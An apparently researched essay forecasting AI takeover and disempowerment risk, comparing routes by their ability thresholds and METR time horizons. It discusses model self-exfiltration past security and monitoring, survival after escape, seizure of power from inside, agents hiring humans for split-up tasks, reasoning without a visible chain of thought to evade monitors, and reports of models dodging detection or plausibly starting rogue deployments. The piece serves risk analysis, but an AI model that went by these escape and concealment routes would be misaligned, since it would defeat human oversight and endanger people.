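Security has also improved in response to the models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter isolation, encryption of the model's files, and monitoring of all internal work in which the model uses tools. The monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. To escape, a system would have to hide its actions from these people as well as get past the software.

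The hacking horizon a model needs to escape depends on how well its data center is defended at the time. In Dean's forecast, the fictional Chinese company's best model has a hacking horizon of 4,000 hours by December 2027, which is above the poll's threshold. Dean gives it only a 10% chance of self-exfiltration, down from the 50% that the poll would imply, because the company has adopted the strongest level of security by then.

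OpenAI defines its own "Critical" threshold in words instead of hours. A model reaches it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra meets this definition. That is some evidence of the model's ability to break into systems, but we can't convert it into a time horizon to compare with Dean's 3,000 hours.

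An AI can sometimes end up outside its developer's control without hacking. Copies of an open-weight model are already outside that control, and a government could steal a closed model. In a November 2024 poll that Dean reports, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading US company's model before 2030. The thief might keep the stolen copy under guard, but the developer could no longer monitor it or shut it down.

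Survival is a separate problem, for which Dean sets no threshold. Self-exfiltration only requires storing a copy, which does nothing until it runs on suitable computers. Dean expected the leading models to take up about eight terabytes at the end of 2026, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. The system would have to obtain powerful machines, pay for them, and find others if their owners noticed. Much of this is office work on a screen, so the system would need computer use, where the time horizon was probably still under an hour in September. It could do some of the work through code instead, which would make the short horizon less of an obstacle.

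### Seizure of power from inside

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI gains power without breaking out. Companies and the US government deploy it widely, as they already wanted to do. It uses superhuman planning and persuasion to keep the rollout on course, and its opponents lose credibility. The government comes to depend on it so heavily that a shutdown is very unlikely. The AI helps the United States build robots very quickly, and once there are enough of them, it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

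The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level general AI, though their median estimates were later. But the AI in this ending is superhuman at everything it needs, so the scenario doesn't show how much skill at persuasion or planning would be enough.

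Takeover could require fairly little persuasion, because people who already want to use a system need only reassurance when something looks wrong. The system would need to conceal its aims, because people could still shut it down during most of the takeover. It would also need to plan against people who are trying to stop it.

Not every AI takeover would require robots. Human rulers seize states by giving orders that other people carry out, and an AI that controlled a government could do the same. To survive without people later, though, it would need robots to maintain the power stations and replace broken chips. The scenario's ending, in which everyone dies, therefore requires robots.

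### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI system seeking power. According to the paper, institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because economies, states and cultures can't function without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labor and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so companies need people as both workers and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

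If AI did this work better or more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can act more independently of them. This change could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so it does not require hacking, concealment, planning against opponents, or misalignment in individual systems.

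The essential requirement for disempowerment is that AI can compete with people in almost all of their roles in society, from office work to companionship. It might not need to replace everyone, though. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages first rise as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

How much physical work AI would need to do depends on how far disempowerment goes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, and a worse one, in which they struggle to afford necessities. The milder outcome could come mainly from automating office work and management. The worse one would presumably also require machines that could run farms, power stations and transport. Soldiers and police are another check on disempowerment, because they can refuse orders or let a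 government fall. To remove that check, a state would need surveillance systems and autonomous weapons that could do much of their work.

Influencing culture may take less skill than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models. A few lines of text could then make unrelated models behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but the character spread without any human or AI planning it.

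Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice this process and still struggle to stop it, because using one institution to fix another can make the problem worse. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to support everyone who had lost their income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes their scenario and a related one, and points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption matters because this route to disempowerment requires AI to have a wide range of abilities. If progress stopped partway, institutions would still need people for whatever AI couldn't do.

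A time horizon is a poor measure for gradual disempowerment because AI's success at office work hardly depends on how long a task takes people, as Mertens and colleagues found. Kulveit and colleagues propose instead tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, of major corporate decisions, and of the most widely consumed media.

### The routes and the domains that test them

The table compares what each route needs with what evaluators have measured. The entries for the routes are judgments based on the accounts above.

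| Ability | Automated research | Escape and survival | Seizure from inside | Gradual disempowerment | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI research | Essential | Helps | Helps | Helps | Horizon of about a working week |
| Mathematics | Helps | Not essential | Not essential | Helps | Long horizon of unknown length |
| Hacking | Not essential | Essential, unless people release or steal the model | Helps | Not essential | Horizon of hours; the newest models exceed the tests |
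| Computer use and office work | Helps | Essential for survival | Essential | Essential | Rough horizon under an hour for computer use; mainly scores for office work |
| Persuasion | Not essential | Helps | Essential | Helps | Not among METR's domains |
| Planning against opponents | Not essential | Essential | Essential | Not essential | Scores on related tests |
| Physical action | Not essential | Not essential | Essential only for surviving without people | Essential for replacing soldiers and manual workers | Horizon for driving; scores for simulated robots |
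| Concealment | Essential only if the AI is misaligned and people are still checking it | Essential | Essential | Not essential | Horizon of minutes for unwritten reasoning, a partial substitute |

The research route requires most of the best-measured abilities. Mathematics has some of the longest time horizons, but none of the routes strictly requires it. Seizure from inside depends most on the abilities that have been measured least.

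### Persuasion

METR (2025) did not measure time horizons for persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues note that most tests of AI systems focus on technical tasks that are easy to score, and they call for tests of how strongly these systems can influence people emotionally.

Human working time may be a poor measure of how hard persuasion is. A skilled person can usually solve a programming task given enough time, but persuading a government minister might take five minutes or be impossible, depending on the minister and on who else is giving advice. A more natural test would compare how many people change their minds after talking to an AI with how many do so after talking to a skilled human.

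Such a test would also have to match the AI's route to takeover or disempowerment. An AI trying to get past a trained security officer has to persuade a skeptic who needs to say no only once, whereas a company's AI companion can influence people over months of friendly conversation that they chose to have. Kulveit and colleagues note that a growing number of people already describe AI models as close friends. Money can also replace persuasive skill, as when the tobacco industry spent decades shaping laws and public attitudes.

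### Planning against opponents

Hacking tests on whole networks come closest to measuring this ability. But even in Zero Energy, no security staff fought back, so the models' success there is stronger evidence that they can plan around obstacles than that they can plan against opponents.

Puzzles and written questions are further from the real task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model solved 78% of 900 chess puzzles without writing out any reasoning. The model also scored 85% on 97 open-ended questions about strategic scheming. Each question takes one answer, so these scores don't measure how well the model would handle an opponent who can change tactics, call for help or cut the power.

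Such opponents make it hard to state a threshold in hours, because the ratio between the two sides' horizons matters more than either horizon alone. If people defend themselves with AI of similar strength, a longer horizon may give an attacker no advantage. In the same January 2025 poll, respondents considered two countries using AI to sabotage each other's AI research. They estimated that if one side's hacking horizon was a day, the other side would need a horizon of about 23 days to extend its lead by a month within three months. Dean took this to mean that a side needs a 10- to 50-fold advantage.

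### Acting in the physical world

METR's results for driving and simulated robots don't cover the physical tasks that would matter most in a takeover, such as repairing a power station or building a chip factory.

Physical control depends on the number of robots as well as their skill. A single robot would not threaten a country even if it could do a month of skilled repairs, but a million less capable ones might. Factories take time to build and regulators can delay them, so *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats these delays as a limit separate from AI progress. Until the robots exist, an AI would need people to do physical work, and they could refuse or report it.

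### Concealment and reasoning without written steps

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it to look for bad intentions. A model that can solve harder problems without writing anything down gives developers less to read. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) tests this ability in mathematics by having models answer without a chain of thought.

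Greenblatt applied METR's method to fairly easy mathematics problems and found a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The best horizon was doubling about every nine months. Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical AIME contestant would take on the problems, rather than timing people, and found the estimates roughly reasonable.

The September 2026 estimate for GPT-6 Astra used a broader set of 31 short-answer benchmarks. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks in the full suite, so the horizon depends heavily on how the analysis deals with them:

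| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Using the 31 benchmarks as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, all with a score of zero | 19 minutes |
| Leaving out the benchmarks on which scores hardly varied | 9 minutes |

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives 15 to 40 minutes as the probable range and notes that AISI found 30 minutes on mathematics alone. A commenter questioned the use of imaginary benchmarks of long tasks, because nothing in the data shows that the model would score zero on them, as the estimate assumes. The reply was that the curve isn't informative without longer tasks either, and that the model failed many shorter puzzles. The objection is good, because assuming a zero on every long task can only lower the estimate.

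Horizons also differ widely between tasks, which a single figure doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles and 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage. With the imaginary benchmarks included, its 80% horizon was about a twelfth of its 50% horizon. Such a gap can appear when a test combines tasks with very different horizons.

The comparison is cleaner within mathematics. GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of roughly 15 to 24 minutes on competition problems, depending on the statistical method. That is two to three doublings above Greenblatt's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in a little over eight months, while Greenblatt's trend predicted about one doubling in that time. Growth seems to have sped up, though uncertainty about how long the problems take humans could account for part of the difference.

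OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that it could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the model's written reasoning, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The model was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, so these findings are evidence about its ability to evade monitoring rather than its aims.

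People disagree about how much unwritten reasoning would be dangerous. One commenter on the September estimate argued that a few minutes is enough for a person to consider escaping, and that a model could repeat such thoughts throughout a long task. Another thought that even an hour would be too little for serious long-term planning if AI companies were reasonably competent at monitoring. If a plan would take a skilled person weeks to work out, a model would probably still need to write notes, which overseers could find if they kept the records and read them carefully.

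## What it means for one domain to govern the risk

Most routes to takeover or disempowerment require AI systems to reach a threshold in each of several abilities. A route becomes possible when they reach the last of its thresholds, and the danger begins when the first route becomes possible. The domain that governs the risk is the one in which AI systems reach the last threshold for that first route.

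Suppose a domain has a horizon of h today and a doubling time of T months, and a route needs a horizon of θ there. Then:

- months until AI systems cross the threshold = T · log₂(θ / h), or zero if h is already longer than θ
- month in which a route opens = the latest crossing among the domains it needs
- month in which the danger begins = the earliest opening among all routes

### An example with two routes

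This example uses invented numbers. The computer-use route needs software and computer use, and the hacking route needs software and hacking.

| Route | Domain | Horizon now | Threshold | Doubling time | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use route | Software | 40 hours | 160 hours | 4 months | Month 8 |
| Computer-use route | Computer use | 1 hour | 8 hours | 6 months | Month 18 |
| Hacking route | Software | 40 hours | 640 hours | 4 months | Month 16 |
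| Hacking route | Hacking | 20 hours | 80 hours | 5 months | Month 10 |

The hacking route opens in month 16 and the computer-use route in month 18, so the danger begins in month 16 and software governs the risk. Software governs because the hacking route requires such a long software horizon, even though software has the longest horizon and the fastest growth of the three domains. The governing domain therefore need not be the one where AI is weakest.

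Progress in other domains can still change the date. If computer use crossed its threshold before month 16, the computer-use route would open first, but slower progress in computer use would not affect the date. Slower progress in software would delay the danger by at most two months, until the computer-use route opens in month 18, unless software slowed enough to delay that route too. If software doubled every two months instead of four, the hacking route would open in month 10 and hacking would govern the risk.

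Economists use a similar structure to explain why automation raises output slowly. In a model of the US economy, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine the outputs Y₁, Y₂ and so on of different tasks like this:

total output = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Here it is below 1, which makes every task essential. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, total output is 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If the tasks produce 100 and 1, total output is 0.99. Doubling the stronger task raises it to 0.995, while doubling the weaker one raises it to 1.96. Within each task, however, machines and people can replace each other, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Similarly, an AI needs every ability that its route to takeover requires, but it can get each one in any way that works.

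Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI, because large gains require automating the vast majority of them, but may speed up the risks. Damaging one link can do great harm, and an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system. AI may therefore need to be capable in far fewer domains to cause harm by breaking something than by replacing people.

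### Replacing a missing ability

If code could replace all the computer use in the example, the computer-use route would need only 160-hour software tasks and would become available in month 8. Software would still govern the risk, but the danger would begin eight months earlier. If code could replace only some of the computer use, lowering the computer-use threshold from eight hours to four, the route would become available in month 12 and computer use would govern the risk.

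The evidence better fits partial replacement. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) gave AI agents the same 440 desktop tasks, either through the screen or through a set of commands for each application. The best screen agent completed 59.1% and the best command agent 48.2%. Supplying missing commands raised the command agent's score to 69.3%, but the paper treats this as an upper bound because the researchers used the automatic graders to identify them. The command agent completed every task in a game-design program but only 9.8% of graphics-debugging tasks, of which the screen agent completed 51.2%.

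Those agents couldn't write whatever code they liked, though a real system might. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) removed that restriction on OSWorld-Verified and gave the agents no special method for controlling a screen. GPT-5.5 scored 54.0% this way, or 71.8% after an audit of the results, compared with 78.7% as a dedicated screen agent. The benchmark partly explains these scores, since Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks in *OSWorld* need only typed commands and that scripts can do much of the work in another 30%. Code can clearly replace a lot of computer use, but a route stays closed if it requires computer use that code can't replace.

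An AI system could also pay people to do what it can't. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs for people. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 postings on the site. Of these, 99 came through channels built for software, and the median pay was $25 per worker. The site labeled all 99 posters as human, so workers had no reliable way to tell who was employing them.

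The helpers don't have to know what they are helping with. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* explains that the agent could split a crime into harmless-looking jobs and give each to a different person.

So far there is better evidence that agents can advertise for help than that they can get it. A person may have been behind any of the 99 postings, and 35 of the 37 marked as completed had no record of a worker being hired. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, found no general system through which an agent could recruit, pay and check human workers across institutions.

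An AI system that hires people must also manage them, which means choosing helpers, instructing them, checking their work and keeping them from reporting the system. Suppose a system could do this well enough by month 12. A third route would then open in the example that month, requiring both 160-hour software tasks and the ability to manage people. The governing domain would be managing people, which has no measured horizon.

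A forecast that misses a substitute may date the danger too late, because another route to the danger can only bring the date forward or leave it unchanged. Missing a requirement may make the date too early, since an added requirement can only postpone the danger or have no effect on its timing.

### When a threshold is wrong

A fourfold error in a threshold is two doublings, or eight months in software, ten in hacking and twelve in computer use. The table changes one threshold in the example at a time:

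| Threshold changed | If it is a quarter as long | If it is four times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Software, computer-use route | Month 16, software governs | Month 16, software governs |
| Computer use | Month 8, software governs | Month 16, software governs |
| Software, hacking route | Month 10, hacking governs | Month 18, computer use governs |
| Hacking | Month 16, software governs | Month 18, computer use governs |

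Half of these errors make no difference, and the others move the date to between month 8 and month 18. The effect is larger if all four thresholds are wrong in the same direction. If they were all a quarter as long, the danger would begin in month 6 and computer use would govern the risk. If they were all four times as long, it would begin in month 24 and software would govern.

Real estimates differ by much more than a factor of four. In *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated the horizon an AI would need to do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. The 80-fold difference is 6.3 doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

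People also revise thresholds when they see new models. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier, given the four-month doubling time he assumed.

A threshold can also move because defenders are improving. Suppose their work in the example doubles the hacking threshold every ten months. AI systems would then gain only half a doubling on it every five months, so the hacking route would open in month 20 instead of month ten, after the computer-use route opens in month 18. If the threshold doubled every five months, AI systems would never reach it.

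### How often an attempt has to succeed

The thresholds in the example assume that an AI system succeeds half the time in each domain. If the system can easily retry and nobody notices its failures, a 5% success rate may be enough. On METR's curve with its usual slope of 0.6, a system's 5% horizon is 30 times its 50% horizon. By that standard, both routes in the example are already open.

Models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so a system with a 5% success rate might need to try many targets rather than retry one.

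If one failure would expose the system, it may need to succeed 99% of the time. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. That adds 7.7 doublings to each threshold, so the danger is delayed until month 48 and hacking becomes the domain that governs the risk.

Different parts of a route can also need different success rates. A system might keep rewriting its software in private until the software works, but have only one chance to break into a monitored network. If only the hacking had to succeed 99% of the time, the hacking route would still open in month 48, but the computer-use route would open in month 18.

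Requiring a high success rate also makes the date depend on the shape of the fitted curve. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. A system that succeeds at half of day-long tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks. The horizon at success rate p would be ln(p) / ln(q) times the horizon at success rate q. The 99% horizon would therefore be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon.

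Hamilton (2026) tested this idea on METR's data and found that the chance of failure instead falls as a task goes on. His curve and METR's fit the data about equally well and nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, but they differ greatly for rarer failures. Ord accepts this correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and notes that Hamilton's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve. Shortening the horizons in the example by the same factor would postpone the danger from month 48 to month 70.

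More data could narrow this range, but METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Even below 99%, the horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. For software tasks that are easy to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but 90% horizons of only hours or days.

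### Whether the assumptions hold

The definition treats a threshold as a sharp line, but success rises gradually as a horizon grows. We can calculate each route's chance of success in the example from METR's curve, again with a slope of 0.6, if success in one domain doesn't depend on success in the other:

| Month | Computer-use route | Hacking route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2% |
| 8 | 13% | 10% |
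| 16 | 35% | 34% |

By the definition, the hacking route opens first, but the computer-use route has a slightly better chance of success in all three months. In month 16, the computer-use route's software part succeeds 77% of the time and its computer-use part 45%, just short of the threshold, while the hacking route's parts succeed 50% and 67% of the time. When two routes open within a few months of each other, as these do, it makes little sense to say that one domain governs the risk. The opening date also doesn't mark a sharp start to the risk, since a one-in-ten chance of success in month 8 could be dangerous.

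The definition also assumes that AI systems acquire abilities separately and in parallel. In one of their models, Lifland and Jurkovic instead listed milestones that each add a difficulty to the previous one, such as working in a large code base or without ready-made tests, and added up the time needed for each. Lifland's median estimates total about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress, while the longest single step takes 18. Counting only the longest step would be right if AI systems overcame all the difficulties in parallel. Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that if one step turned out to be hard, the others probably would too.

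Progress in one domain can speed up the rest. Suppose that in month 8 of the example, AI systems become good enough at software to halve the doubling time in every domain from then on. The hacking route would then open in month 12 instead of month 16. Software would meet the definition of the governing domain, but it would also have sped up the other domains.

How the steps that an AI system can't do are spread through a plan also matters. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model production as a series of steps and let a firm give AI a continuous run of them. A step that people do better can still be cheaper to give to AI if AI also does the steps around it. By the same logic, an AI system that can't do ten scattered steps of a plan may have a harder time than one that can't do ten consecutive steps, because it would have to hand work over to people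 more often, and each handover could expose it.

Human time is a questionable unit for long thresholds. The 640 software hours in the example are about four months of full-time work. METR points out that most tasks of that length involve working with other people, while every task in its suite is self-contained. So it is unclear whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or without any. The threshold also depends heavily on which tasks are used and how people are timed. Lifland estimated it at 10 years for tasks like METR's, using METR's way of timing people, and at six months for the same milestone when measured on real work, timed with the best people.

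People also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that an AI system might therefore never reach a 50% success rate at every task length, even if it outperformed people at all of them. In METR's data, as Ord describes them, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A threshold of 50% success on 640-hour tasks could demand more than any human conspirator would achieve, so some thresholds might be better stated as a success rate relative to that of skilled people.

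### Date, severity and inclination

The domain that governs when the danger begins may not govern how severe it becomes. In month 16 of the example, AI systems have a software horizon of 640 hours, a hacking horizon of about 184 hours and a computer-use horizon of just over six hours. If a system escaped from its developer through the hacking route, its weakness at computer use might limit how much money and equipment it could obtain, in which case computer use would govern the severity. A later route could also matter more than an earlier one. If the computer-use route led to a permanent takeover and the hacking route to an intrusion that people could reverse, month 18 would matter more than month 16.

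AI systems also may not take a route that is open to them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment found that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. Such a deployment falls well short of a takeover, so its thresholds could be far lower.

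Inclination is in effect another requirement for every route that depends on misaligned systems, but it has no horizon or doubling time. In the example, the danger would begin in month 16 if misaligned systems already existed. If the first one appeared in month 20, the danger would begin then, and no domain of ability would govern the date.

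## Three answers to the question of which domain governs

A route to takeover or disempowerment opens once AI systems have crossed every threshold it requires, so choosing a governing domain means predicting which route will open first. The governing domain could be software and AI research, because systems that automated research might soon raise time horizons in every other domain. It could be hacking and concealment, because a system might escape human control before it could automate research. Or it could be the ordinary skills that AI is slowest to learn, such as repairing machines and running institutions, because people keep their leverage while AI depends on them for that work.

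### Software and AI research

The argument for AI research has three premises:

1. AI systems will soon be able to do AI research without human help.
2. Once they can, AI will improve much faster.
3. The improvement will extend to abilities in which AI is now weak.

If all of this is true, today's gaps between domains won't last long. Suppose AI systems are eight doublings short of a threshold in a slow domain, where horizons double every six months. At that pace they cross it in month 48. If automated research begins in month 12 and makes progress ten times as fast, they cross it before month 16. The slow domain would still be the last to reach its threshold, so by definition it would govern any route that needs it, but the date would depend largely on when research was automated.

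The main evidence that research is speeding up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

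METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate depends a good deal on the analysis, as the figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show:

| Analysis | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
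| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions include the bottleneck analysis, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most for a forecast.

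Doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than double the research work, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because developers train them with more computing power (compute) and because researchers find more efficient methods. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, so the methods must have improved more than twice as fast. If methods and compute had contributed equally before, the methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

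Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, finding them three times as fast takes nine times as much work. Cotra first estimates four to nine times, then raises this to roughly ten because the easiest ideas run out, though she is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

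METR's report also led the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to bring its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate and is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

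They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods gave different dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
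|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in automated research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods use recent data from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasts would be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

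Direct tests of research ability give the argument less support. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model had solved before, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its ability. But on a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. AI systems also designed evaluations for METR staff, who in November found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

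Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent, on their own, a new way to improve a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which people devised a way for a model to learn from its own mistakes.

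On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and after an adjustment for training time it achieved only 15%, apparently by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 fell short of the human result even though they had probably learned of the human method in training. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. This was only one test against one human invention. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago.

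These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because AI could double the speed of research by writing code and running experiments while people choose the direction. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that this could change soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but added that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Doubling the speed of research wouldn't show that full automation is near, because the remaining work may be the hardest to automate.

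Even full automation might not make progress accelerate without limit. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simplified version of this idea, each improvement speeds up research enough to produce another improvement r times as large. The total improvement is then:

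1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r is below 1

The process can keep itself going only if r is at least 1. If the feedback is five times too weak for that, r is 0.2 and the later improvements add 25% to the first. If it is ten times too weak, r is 0.1 and they add 11%.

Naam's reasons, as Smith summarizes them in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), are that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each advance is harder than the last, and that faster progress requires exponentially more computing power and money. AI can't produce computing power and money as quickly as it writes code. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies another limit, the time each pass through the feedback loop takes. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if that time rapidly approaches zero. But growth can be faster than exponential without approaching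 infinity at a fixed date, and that would be enough for the argument that research governs.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disagrees, arguing from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Naam also wrote in September, less than six weeks before METR's report appeared, that there was no sign of acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the report rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because extra work from AI would have made little difference if a shortage of computing power for experiments had tightly limited research. Davidson still thinks a shortage could slow research later, and that AI progress could speed up or slow down after full automation.

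How much this reply proves depends on what caused the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but developers also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more of that as AI made its researchers more productive. He uses this model:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

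Anthropic would need 7.4 times as much labor to triple software progress through labor alone, or 4.2 times as much if experiment compute also doubled. Tadepalli calculates that counting this compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below half. That would weaken the feedback from better AI to faster progress, since better AI doesn't automatically come with more chips.

The argument can still hold without runaway progress. Davidson expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't keep accelerating. In the slow-domain example, that would move the crossing from month 48 to between months 24 and 30. Research would still have a large effect on the date, but an eight-doubling gap would last at least another year after automation.

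There is less evidence that faster research would improve AI in the domains where it is weak. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that AI is worse than people at almost everything, but argues that advances in AI research are general. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it also proved good at generating images. Patel imagines automated researchers compressing the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a year.

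Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that the hard part is turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can pursue without gaming it. Patel replies that good general measures exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a new video game. These might capture progress in office work, but they are less convincing for robots, which also need physical trials. If a domain kept its old pace despite automated research, the crossing in the example would stay at month 48.

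The clearest evidence against this answer would be software horizons growing faster while doubling times in computer use, driving and robotics stayed the same. Computer use seems to have kept pace with software so far, but the effect of full automation is still untested. If new models repeatedly failed to invent methods they hadn't seen, that would count against automation arriving soon. If AI took over most research tasks but progress stayed at only twice its old rate, automation would matter less than the argument assumes.

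### Hacking and concealment

A system could slip out of human control without being able to improve AI. The argument that hacking and concealment govern has these premises:

1. AI systems will be able to get past security and monitoring before they can automate research.
2. People won't reliably regain control of a system that does so.
3. The system will be able to acquire the other abilities it needs, or manage without them.

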